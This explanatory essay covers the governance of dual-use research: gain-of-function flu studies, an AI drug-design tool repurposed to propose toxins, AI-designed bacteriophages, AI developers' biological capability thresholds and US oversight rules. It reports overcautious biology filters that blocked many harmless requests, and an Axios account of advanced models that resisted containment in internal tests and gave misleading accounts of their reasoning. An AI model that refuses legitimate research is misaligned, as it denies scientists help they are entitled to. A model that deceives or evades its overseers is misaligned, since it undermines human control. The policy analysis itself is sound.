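Lipsitch and Galvani based their test on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War. The code requires an experiment to yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". It protects participants, and Lipsitch and Galvani extend this protection to everyone the experiment might endanger. Under their test, a dangerous study is unjustified if a safer one can answer the question or bring the same health benefit.

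American rules already asked whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani would also count research on a different question as an alternative if it protected people just as well. Scientists could study flu with computer models, with isolated parts of a virus, or with seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. A vaccine that worked against all strains, or a faster way to manufacture vaccines, would save lives even if nobody discovered how bird flu might become contagious among people.

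Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed that the alternatives were useful but denied that they could replace the disputed experiments. Fouchier said the alternatives "alone will never lead to solid conclusions" about how bird flu adapts to mammals, and that only work with infectious viruses could provide proof. Kawaoka warned that H5N1 multiplies faster than seasonal flu and affects different organs, so relying on the safer studies could mislead people and even do harm.

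Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding of how flu spreads among people would eventually require intact viruses, and that their alternatives might not answer exactly the same question. Fouchier wanted to know whether this virus could become contagious among mammals, and for that he probably did need to make one that was. But his critics' goal was to reduce deaths from flu, and many other kinds of research could help with that.

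Evans thinks a rule about "the same question" excludes almost nothing, because changing an experiment's method nearly always changes its question a little. Scientists might object that choosing their questions for them violates their freedom. Evans answers that funders already turn down most questions when they choose which goals to fund, so asking for a safer route to the same goal adds only a small restriction.

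He also shows that a project can be the wrong choice even when its expected benefit far exceeds its expected harm, because a safer project may be better. Suppose an experiment has a 90% chance of producing a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. On balance, it saves an expected 8.9 million lives. A safer experiment with the same probabilities would save 9.9 million people if it succeeded and kill 10 million if it went wrong, for an expected 8.909 million lives saved. A committee that considered only the original proposal would approve it, even though the safer experiment would save 9,000 more lives in expectation and kill a hundredth as many people if it went wrong.

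The test does not rule out all gain-of-function work, however. Evans cites a 2016 analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found this research uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for flu and 3 of 13 for coronaviruses. Most of the goals could therefore be pursued in other ways, but critics are wrong to say that there is always an alternative. During the funding pause, officials let some MERS studies continue because the studies aimed to develop an animal in which scientists could study the disease. Evans thinks this purpose may have justified them. He is much more critical of a study that enabled a bird flu virus to spread among mammals, in which it had never been recorded.

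A safer alternative also has to meet the same conditions as the dangerous study. Vaccines against all flu strains were still in trials in 2014, and Lipsitch and Galvani said only that such vaccines might prove more useful with further development. If a committee rejects a dangerous project in favor of an alternative that never works, it loses the benefits of both. Before rejecting the project, the committee should ask who will carry out the safer study and what happens if that study fails.

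### Did the benefits arrive?

Five years after the bird flu papers, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the anticipated benefits had "yet to materialize". There had been no bird flu pandemic in that period, so nobody could fully test the promise of early warning. But officials could still have used the results to choose vaccines or redirect monitoring, so the lack of clear successes counts against the more confident predictions.

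COVID-19 was a harder test for similar work on coronaviruses. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research* found no evidence that it had helped anyone predict the strain that caused the pandemic or choose a vaccine. Genome sequencing, rapid diagnosis and decades of research on vaccine technology helped most. The comparison is a little unfair, because American funding for the work had resumed only two years earlier and nobody was known to have done such experiments on the virus responsible. It is also a poor guide to the value of flu work, because officials regularly have to choose flu vaccine strains. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought the pandemic had supported some arguments on each side.

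Defenders can point to a much longer record of successes if they count every experiment that gives an organism a new property. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, include the work that established DNA as the genetic material and the engineered cells that now produce insulin. But these successes don't show that making a flu virus more contagious was worthwhile, because a cell that makes insulin can't start a pandemic.

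The definition in the 2026 policy may be too broad. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the categories of research the definition covers would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. The society favors funding safer facilities and better training instead. Those measures would reduce the danger of accidents but not of misuse.

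The best remaining argument for the 2011 experiments is that they changed the minds of people who thought H5N1 could not spread between mammals. They did not prove that it could spread between people, because ferrets are an imperfect guide to humans. Only the first demonstration can have this benefit, so a funder would need a different reason to pay for another.

### Studies that measure danger

Some projects are meant to show how serious a danger is, rather than to produce a vaccine or a treatment. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described the best-known example, from chemistry, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to design medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological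 weapons.

The company's researchers wrote that they had never seriously considered how someone might misuse their software. But a program that helps chemists avoid poisonous molecules contains information about what makes molecules poisonous, which could also help someone who wanted a poison. To find out how much it would help, they set the program to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

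The researchers did not make any of the molecules or investigate how to make them. They also withheld the designs and the details needed to repeat the exercise. They still felt that they had crossed a moral line, because although they could erase the molecules, "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". They suggested that companies control access to such software, train scientists in ethics and set up a way to report suspected misuse.

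The paper received worldwide press coverage, much of it alarmed, and became a standard example in debates about AI and weapons. Sceptics replied that making a weapon takes much more than a computer design. Someone would still have to make the chemical without being poisoned, and existing nerve agents are already deadly enough for any attacker, so the paper probably gave non-experts little help. Others worried that it would give someone the idea of trying.

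The project still has a fairly strong defensive justification. The researchers' surprise suggests that a purely theoretical warning would have persuaded few of their colleagues, and software companies can restrict access much faster than governments can immunise a population. But the argument would be weaker for a second team that wanted to repeat the exercise with a better program, because chemists already know about the problem and a more capable program might find something worse.

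A test can also help the people it is meant to stop. BlueDot gives the example of a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, that tests whether AI models can help with dangerous biology. Developers can use the results to restrict a model before releasing it. But if the benchmark becomes public, someone planning an attack could use it to choose the most helpful model, and the questions might guide them toward harmful answers. Searching for weaknesses in biosecurity creates a similar problem, because attackers could exploit the reported weaknesses until somebody fixes them.

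Researchers can often measure a danger without creating much more of it. The American trial of novices, for example, measured practical skill with separate tasks that did not form a complete project. A group could keep its test questions private and publish only the scores, or give its detailed findings only to the people able to fix the problem. BlueDot advises checking beforehand that those people want the work, since a tool that only attackers use is worse than no tool. A group should also decide at the start what result would be convincing enough to stop. If a harmless version of a test already shows that a company must restrict its product, running the dangerous version adds risk without changing the company's decision.

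### Putting defences first

Nick Bostrom has argued since 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, as well as ask whether a dangerous project should be done at all. His proposal, differential technology development, is to speed up work that protects people and delay work that mainly adds danger. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) and also recommended favouring technologies that could replace more dangerous ones.

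The order in which two technologies arrive can matter a lot even if both are certain to arrive. In the earlier example of a defence that removes 90% of the danger, delaying the technique three years until the defence was ready prevented 300 of the 470 expected deaths. Finishing the defence three years sooner instead would have prevented 270 without delaying the technique.

The safest defences work against many threats, so nobody has to create a particular threat to develop them. Examples include cleaner indoor air, better masks, monitoring sewage for disease, and faster vaccine production. BlueDot would encourage people to work openly on low-risk detection methods, treatments that work against many pathogens, and policy analysis. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and the sequences they order. Edward You, who helped establish this practice, argues in Issues in Science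 and Technology that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI could improve biosecurity as to how AI threatens it.

Most of these measures would also save lives in a natural epidemic, so they are worth having even if no attack comes. Their benefits don't depend on correctly guessing which virus will cause the next pandemic. The need for that guess was one of the main weaknesses of the case for the bird flu experiments.

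It is often hard to tell whether a project is defensive. The team that recreated horsepox was working on a smallpox vaccine, but Inglesby thought its paper made smallpox easier to produce. Faster DNA synthesis helps both people who design vaccines and people who want a pathogen they couldn't otherwise get. A group should ask who could use the result and how soon, because its own intentions don't settle whether the project is defensive. Screening DNA orders favours defenders, because a fairly small number of companies can do it and an attacker gains little from being able to screen. A simple laboratory technique is harder to classify, since a hospital and an attacker could both start using it as soon as it was published.

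Funders could make the problem worse by offering money for defensive work, because applicants would have a reason to describe nearly everything as defensive. Delaying a project can also delay a defence that nobody foresaw, and a delay by one group may achieve little if others carry on. The proposal therefore works best when the dangerous and protective parts of a project can be separated. The imaginary committee could offer to pay for the new treatment now, using the existing technique in a few specialist laboratories, and postpone the simplification until the team can name a defence against its misuse. The treatment would cost more and reach fewer patients at first, and the committee would have to consider the harm to those who went without it when deciding whether to wait.

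## What changes when the project is an AI model?

The imaginary committee could fund the new treatment and postpone the simpler technique because they are separate pieces of work. An AI model is harder to split this way. A model that can help a doctoral student work out why an experiment failed can often give the same help to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Its developers may not know how good that help is until they have built the model.

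Developers train an AI model by using huge amounts of data to adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine its output. A biological design model is trained on biological data and proposes new proteins, genes or genomes. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, is trained largely on text and can help with almost any task people can describe in writing.

### How a model differs from a laboratory study

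A laboratory study usually has one main purpose, so reviewers can compare its danger with the value of achieving that purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and their combined value will nearly always look larger than the harm from one kind of misuse. But developers can usually restrict a dangerous ability and keep the rest of the model, so the benefits of that ability have to justify its danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would save 10,000 lives through all its uses and add 3,000 expected deaths through the misuse of biology. Releasing it would still be worse than releasing a version with restricted biology that would save 9,500 lives and add only 300 expected deaths. The unrestricted version would save 500 more people but add 2,700 more expected deaths.

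Developers can also only partly foresee a model's abilities. The mousepox team was surprised by its result, but it knew it was working on a virus. A company that wants a model to reason better about mathematics and software may find that it has also made the model more useful for virology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to allow for this in its first safety policy in 2023 by calling for a sixfold margin of scale, so that tests would give some warning before a larger model became dangerous. A year later, the company admitted that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, though it thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly as models grew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nonetheless lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its work on whether models might act against their developers' wishes. A sudden change in biological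 ability would cause the same difficulty.

The third difference, which matters most for non-experts, is that a model can answer a beginner's questions as they come up. It may therefore replace some of the judgment that people usually get from a mentor. A scientific paper gives every reader the same information, and a beginner who fails has to find out why alone or ask an expert.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with its model Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a test of this with a harmless aim. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included an expert in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had an expert, and the best team without one beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven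 of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

These people were already biologists, so the test shows that a model can help experts work in another specialty, which requires bridging a much smaller gap than the one between a novice and an expert. Other testers found that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while other users carried those errors into their later work. The results of the American trial of novices were consistent with this.

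### Viruses that infect only bacteria

Developers can still make some choices before they know what a model will do. The best recent example is a project that used AI to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Designing a whole genome is difficult because its parts depend on one another. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Science*, 6 August 2026) points out that a single mutation can stop even a very simple genome from working, and that most earlier progress had been with individual genes or small groups of them.

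King and colleagues used genome language models, biological design models that learn patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The template was ΦX174, a small phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested the designs in the laboratory and obtained 16 working phages, which differed in how well they grew. One used a protein only distantly related to the template's, so the models had done more than make small changes to a known virus.

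Researchers hope to treat infections with designed phages. Doctors are running out of antibiotics for some infections, and phages can kill bacteria that have become resistant to antibiotics. Bacteria also become resistant to phages, so a quick way to design new ones would be valuable. A mixture of the designed phages overcame resistance to the original phage in some *E. coli* strains.

The team reduced the danger by choosing a virus that does not infect people. In a series of posts about an early version of the work, King (2025) explained that the team chose phages because they are useful in biotechnology and medicine, and safe and feasible to test in the laboratory. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could design a complete, working genome, and they could test that with a phage as well as with a human virus. They therefore did not have to argue, as the bird flu researchers had,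 that no safer virus would let them answer their question.

The developers of the genome models had also excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. This makes it harder for a stranger to use the models to design something worse than a phage, whereas working with phages keeps the team's own experiments from starting an epidemic. The exclusion does not rule out dangerous uses, but developers apply it before the model exists, and nobody has to keep enforcing it afterwards.

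The main argument about the project is over what other people might do next. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, a professor of synthetic genomics at the University of Manchester, welcomed the paper as a milestone. He said that its significance "extends far beyond phages", because the models seem to be starting to learn the design principles encoded by evolution. This is also a reason to worry about misuse, because if the principles are general, someone could try to extend the work to viruses that infect animals or people, without the precautions that made the original project acceptable.

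*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and researchers had then shown that it worked. According to the review, genome language models still have several limitations, but better models and laboratory automation are making it easier to turn a design into a physical organism. An untrained person would get little from a design model today, because someone still has to make and test its designs.

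A group that wanted to extend the work to human viruses could not use the phage team's justification. New phages might cure infections, but a new virus that infects people would need some other benefit. The group also couldn't justify the project as a test of whether a model can design a working genome, because the phage work already showed that it can. A funder could adopt a rule of paying for AI-designed viruses only if they infect bacteria. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, since the rule doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

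### Thresholds for general-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose models have no equivalent of choosing a phage, because customers want help with everything, including medicine and biology. Their main tool is the capability threshold, which describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. They test each new model and decide whether it has reached the threshold.

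The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its other documents.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
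| What the model can do | Significantly help them to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it | Replace the rare experts whom they would otherwise need to develop a new kind |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic treats both as having reached it | Anthropic judges that neither has reached it |

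Neither threshold describes a complete novice. CB-1 comes closest, and a model that could take a science graduate through such a project would probably help some determined beginners as well. CB-2 concerns expertise that the policy suggests only a few hundred people may have. A model that replaced those experts would remove the barrier that has stopped even well-funded groups.

The policy also suggests measuring CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look small even though the total change was large. But a fixed baseline measures uplift rather than marginal risk, which may be small if a rival already sells something just as good.

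Other developers use similar systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind published its own thresholds, called critical capability levels. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat the product as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry and would activate the corresponding safeguards.

### Where Anthropic drew the line in 2026

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, so it assumes that its strongest models have, and applies protections without waiting for evidence that the models would help a real attacker. Its Mythos 5.1 model scored 58% on a test of virology questions that include images, on which human experts had averaged 22%. The company released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block many requests about biology, and let vetted scientists and organisations use a less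 restricted version.

CB-2 has been a closer call. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it said the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short. Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of two out of four, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic listed the model's weaknesses as a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor calibration, and mistakes that only a real expert would catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement in several of those weaknesses.

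The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed when the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides essentially by intuition, without saying what result would have led to a different conclusion. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. That is a large increase, but readers cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz also doubts that these methods would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

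In practice, Anthropic no longer treats CB-2 as a yes-or-no threshold. It restricted access to dual-use biology in Mythos 5 and its successors even though it judged that none had reached the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes making this approach official. Companies would keep the two thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model has made easier to overcome. This would be an improvement, since a company that names its warning levels in advance has less room to explain away an awkward result. The levels would still guide decisions about how to release a model more than decisions about whether to build it.

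### Is a test after training too late?

If a model reaches either threshold, Anthropic must protect it with measures such as filters on what the public can ask and security against theft, but does not have to stop training. A laboratory that worked this way would first make a virus, then test how dangerous it was, and then decide what protections it needed.

Some people inside the companies think the real decision comes earlier. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from 24 November, describes insiders who want companies to stop training new models entirely. They have a good argument even if misuse is the only concern, because the ability exists once training is over. Thieves could steal the weights, and an employee might use the model without the restrictions that apply to customers. By then the company is also as committed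 to release as a laboratory with a finished paper is to publication.

Unlike a virus, a finished model does no harm to strangers while it is kept on a secure computer, and its developers can add safeguards, retrain it or delete it. Deleting a model is closer to unlearning a result than anything a laboratory can do, although the staff would still know how to train another one. Training is also gradual. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and looks at the trend as well as the final result, so it could in principle stop before training is finished.

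Tests on one model are also evidence about the next. A company that finds its current model just short of CB-2 is choosing a project in the full sense when it decides to train a stronger one, because it knows roughly what it might get. How well the tests predict the next model's abilities depends on how smoothly abilities improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a threshold is 25 points above the current model and that each new model usually gains ten. Two more models with the usual gains would stay below the threshold, but if one new model in ten gains 30 points, there is a 19% chance that one of the next two will cross it. A company that wanted to decide before training would have to stop well below the threshold, and Anthropic's experience with its sixfold margin suggests that nobody yet knows how far below is enough.

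The tests may be too slow to keep up with new versions of a model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out how much the risk judgment depends on labour-intensive work with human testers. A company can run an automated test on every version, but it can't assemble a panel of virologists every week.

A threshold therefore counts as a way of choosing projects only if it can stop the next round of training, and current policies leave open whether it can. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one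 careful developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the argument that careful groups should lead, and it needs the same evidence about rivals as it does elsewhere. Anthropic has promised to follow the stricter recommendations in some cases where it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too.

In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so outsiders can't rely on this statement as they could on a promise to stop at a particular result.

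### Keeping a model inside the company

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and many employees no longer believe that these can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train them at all. Some thought the problem had a technical solution, while others feared that executives would put profit first.

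The researchers' main worry is whether the models can be controlled, rather than biological weapons. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes give misleading accounts of how they reached their answers. One researcher told Mills that models that were actually smarter than people would be able to trick them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. That delay is a small example of a choice made before a model existed, though it only postponed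 the training.

Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces the risk of misuse by strangers, because millions of potential users become a few thousand employees. But if the developers can't control the model, internal use puts it next to the computers and research that it could do most damage to. A thief or a malicious employee could also still misuse it. For the most capable models, Anthropic's policy addresses this risk by recommending that developers restrict what even their chief executives can do with them.

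A company that keeps a powerful model for internal use also has an ability that it denies to everyone else, including the scientists who might use it to build defences, whereas a laboratory that declines to make a virus gives nobody an advantage. One compromise Mills reports is for companies to keep the strongest models and sell particular products based on them, in fields such as science and mathematics.

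### Open models and access for scientists

Safeguards against attackers can also block legitimate biology research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because so many of the blocked requests had been harmless. The model still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the reduction suggests that the original filter had interrupted a lot of legitimate work, and such interruptions are a loss to researchers even if nobody counts them.

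The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests how well models separate safe requests from dangerous ones, using 542 requests that experts wrote and sorted into three levels (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). SecureBio thinks companies should restrict the narrow group of highest-risk topics, open potentially risky biomedical topics to verified researchers, and let everyone use the rest. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless requests in early October and still only about 57% in early November.

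Vetting lets a company help scientists without helping everybody. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do beneficial biomedical research to apply for the less restricted model. If one person in a million would commit mass murder, as assumed earlier, opening a model to 100,000 vetted scientists instead of ten million people would cut the expected number of such users from ten to 0.1. But scientists are more capable of doing harm, and a qualification doesn't prove good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

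Supporters of open models object to letting a company decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. A hospital can use such a model without sending patients' data to an outside company. A university in a poor country doesn't need a foreign company's approval, and safety researchers can examine the model itself instead of relying on what its developer chooses to publish. Open weights also let scientists repeat one another's work exactly. This is difficult when a company runs the model as a service, because the company can change it without notice. SecureBio has also found that the same model can respond differently to the same request on different days.

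These are serious benefits, and for most models they probably outweigh the danger, but they are weakest for a model that may have reached CB-1. A developer can't take back published weights, just as a researcher can't take back a published method. Anyone who can alter a model may also be able to remove its safeguards, and no company can vet the users or notice when one asks about weapons. If Anthropic discovered next year that it had underestimated Mythos 5.1, it could tighten the filters the same day, whereas the developer of an open model could only warn people.

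How much an open model adds to the danger depends on what people can already download. The first open model with a dangerous ability gives that ability to everyone, so the tenth adds much less. Developers who want the benefits of openness could therefore wait to publish a model until it is well behind the most capable ones and other people have had time to test its abilities and prepare for them. They would have to check that people had built some defences in that time, since a model doesn't become harmless just by getting older.

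A smaller model for a particular field offers another option, because its developers can decide what it should be good at. If a team asked the imaginary committee to fund an open biological design model for finding new antibiotics, the committee could agree on condition that the team exclude data on human viruses from training, since the search for antibiotics is unlikely to need it. It could also release the money in stages and have outsiders test the model between stages. The committee should settle these conditions before training begins, because it will have no influence over the model once the weights are public.

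## Who should decide, and do present safeguards work?

A research team may need approval from its employer's biosafety committee, a funder and a government agency before it can start a project, and a journal may review the finished paper. Extra reviewers are useful if they know something the others don't or have less to gain from approving the project. If they all rely on what the applicants tell them, four approvals may give little more protection than one.

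### What each decider knows and wants

Salloch lists the people and bodies who share these decisions, from individual scientists and universities to publishers, governments and WHO. They differ in what they know, what they gain from an approval and when they can step in.

| Decider | Knows most about | Gains from approval | Can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The technique and what makes it hard | Grants, papers, a career | From the first idea onward |
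| University ethics or biosafety committee | The laboratory and the people in it | Income and prestige for the employer, goodwill among colleagues | Before the work starts and at regular reviews |
| Funder | Competing proposals, including safer ones | Results to show for its money | Before the award and at each payment |
| National government | Who might want to misuse the result | Better health, new industries, sometimes a military advantage | At any time, but slowly if it needs a new law |
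| International body | Countries that would share the danger but not the benefit | Little from any one project | Rarely in time to affect a single project |

The researcher understands the project earliest and best, but also has the strongest reason to go ahead. A funder is better placed to choose between projects. It will spend its money on something anyway, so it loses little by refusing one team, and it can see whether another team has a safer way to reach the same goal. But a company that pays for its own research has no separate funder to refuse it.

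Governments may know which groups are looking for a weapon, but they often can't share this with the scientists who review proposals. Governments also aren't neutral, since a defence ministry may want a result that a health ministry would prefer nobody had. International bodies can represent people who would face the danger without sharing the benefit, but they usually have no power to stop a project.

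Lev and Keren argue for dividing responsibility among these parties, so that people with less at stake make some of the judgments. The division works best if each party answers only the questions it can judge. Someone also needs to make the final decision and to know which questions the others have left open.

### Can scientists regulate themselves?

Many scientific organisations would prefer to keep these decisions within science. In 2014 the German Research Foundation and the German National Academy of Sciences recommended that research institutions write their own ethics rules for security-relevant work and set up specialised committees to advise on them. Two years later they suggested that institutions could instead give this task to their existing research ethics committees, which review studies involving human subjects. By March 2018 some institutions had done one or the other, some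 were still planning to, and others did not intend to review such research.

Salloch argues that this kind of self-governance is inadequate. Society lets doctors and scientists set many of their own rules because they know their fields best, but that authority extends only as far as their expertise. A German research ethics committee has at least six members, usually including a judge, a medical ethicist and three people with a background in clinical medicine. They can assess an experiment and its risks to volunteers, but they are unlikely to know which groups want a biological weapon or what has held those groups back. Salloch found no established link between the committees and the security agencies that might know, and she doubts that the agencies could easily share secret information.

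Scientists also have a professional interest in approving research, since even a committee member with no stake in a project works in a system that rewards new results. Salloch adds that professional ethics governs a profession's own members, whereas the danger of misuse comes mostly from outsiders. This point is weaker than the others because a profession can tell its members how to guard against outsiders, as pharmacists' rules about locking up drugs show. But it is much less able to judge who those outsiders are and what they could do.

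She concludes that high-risk research also needs legal oversight. The profession would keep the tasks it does well, such as teaching, raising awareness and advising researchers who come forward with a concern. Her argument is a good reason not to give a committee of scientists the final decision, but it doesn't show that governments would decide better. Officials usually know less about the science and may want the results for their own purposes.

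Salloch reports that Resnik thinks scientists should take the first measures themselves, before the state has to intervene. He prefers to leave review to separate dual-use committees or biosafety committees rather than to committees that protect human subjects, because too many extra duties would distract those committees from protecting subjects. He would settle broader social and political questions through "legislation or administrative policy-making".

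The two positions are fairly close in practice, since both combine professional review with law. They differ mainly over whether lawmakers should first wait for the profession to try regulating itself. Waiting is reasonable for most dangers, because people learn from early failures which rules are needed, but it is a poor plan for a technique that people can't unlearn, since the first serious failure might be the catastrophe.

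### What the codes ask for

CORDIS's *Scientists asked to take responsibility for avoiding the misuse of science* lists five principles from the InterAcademy Panel's 2005 statement. Scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences of their own activities". They should use safe and secure procedures, teach others about the laws and policies against misuse, and report breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone who oversees research or evaluates projects should promote these principles among the people they supervise.

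Both the scientist choosing a project and the person evaluating the proposal therefore have to think about misuse. However, apart from the rule against purely harmful research, these principles don't specify how much danger is too much.

WHO's 2022 framework covers research from the funding decision to publication and offers tools that governments and institutions can adapt. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, compares the framework with other instruments and notes that it is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, but it deals with weapons, does not screen research and has no verification system. The European Union's dual-use regulation is also binding, but it mainly covers exports and has little to do with oversight inside laboratories. Researchers therefore face binding rules on weapons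 and exports, but mostly voluntary advice on which projects to choose.

Nobody knows how well the advice works. Zhang recommends eleven measures and rates the evidence for each. Screening by research institutions, the measure most closely related to the choice of project, is based on agreement among authorities rather than on studies of results, and none of the eleven is based on empirical evidence alone. This is partly unavoidable, because catastrophic misuse is too rare to count the attacks that screening has prevented. But institutions could measure simpler things, such as how often two committees reach the same decision about the same proposal.

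### American rules since May 2025

An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal money for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and required new rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, stopped accepting applications for such work on 7 May. On 18 June it told everyone it funded to check their existing projects, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* gives 30 June as the deadline for reporting anything they found.

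The United States Government's July 2026 policy divides the decision among several people. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution then certifies the application under penalty of law. If the project might qualify, a review body at the institution works with the researcher to assess its risks and benefits and to plan how to keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. This body needs at least five members with suitable scientific knowledge and no conflict of interest. The government encourages institutions to include local residents but does not require it.

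A single national board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Its members must include specialists in law enforcement, national security and ethics as well as biology, and intelligence agencies can contribute information. This largely answers Salloch's objection about expertise. But the board relies heavily on an assessment the researcher helped to write, so it may never learn of a danger the researcher overlooked.

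Each year, the board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. A researcher who makes a false statement so has at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit, although the funding agency is supposed to check the statement too. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding. The same penalties can apply to someone who fails to recognise that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous. This gives researchers a reason to be vigilant, but it may also deter careful people from borderline research.

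By late 2026 most of this system had yet to start. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects on hold until agencies had issued guidance and the national board existed. The board was due by 18 October and the guidance for institutions by 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the flagged NIH projects as paused and included no NIH guidance on the policy. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. Until the system starts, the policy's practical effect is a freeze on flagged projects, and nobody can tell how well the reviews will work.

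Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the new U.S. rules when they take effect, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A project counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether a project meets that standard.

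### The work that the rules miss

The ban applies to federal money, so the same experiment can face very different rules depending on who pays for it.

| Research | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | No dangerous gain-of-function research, and national review of anything that might become it |
| Privately funded, at an institution that receives federal life-science money | The institution must evaluate the project and report it each year if it might qualify, but need not stop it |
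| Done by a company with no federal money | Nothing, although ignoring the government's advice may hurt the company if it later seeks federal money |
| Purely computational | Nothing, unless the project involves certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals |

The government's list of outcomes includes recreating an extinct pathogen. But the ban would not have stopped the horsepox project, because a private company paid for it and a Canadian university carried it out. The main limits on computational work are the thresholds that AI developers set for themselves.

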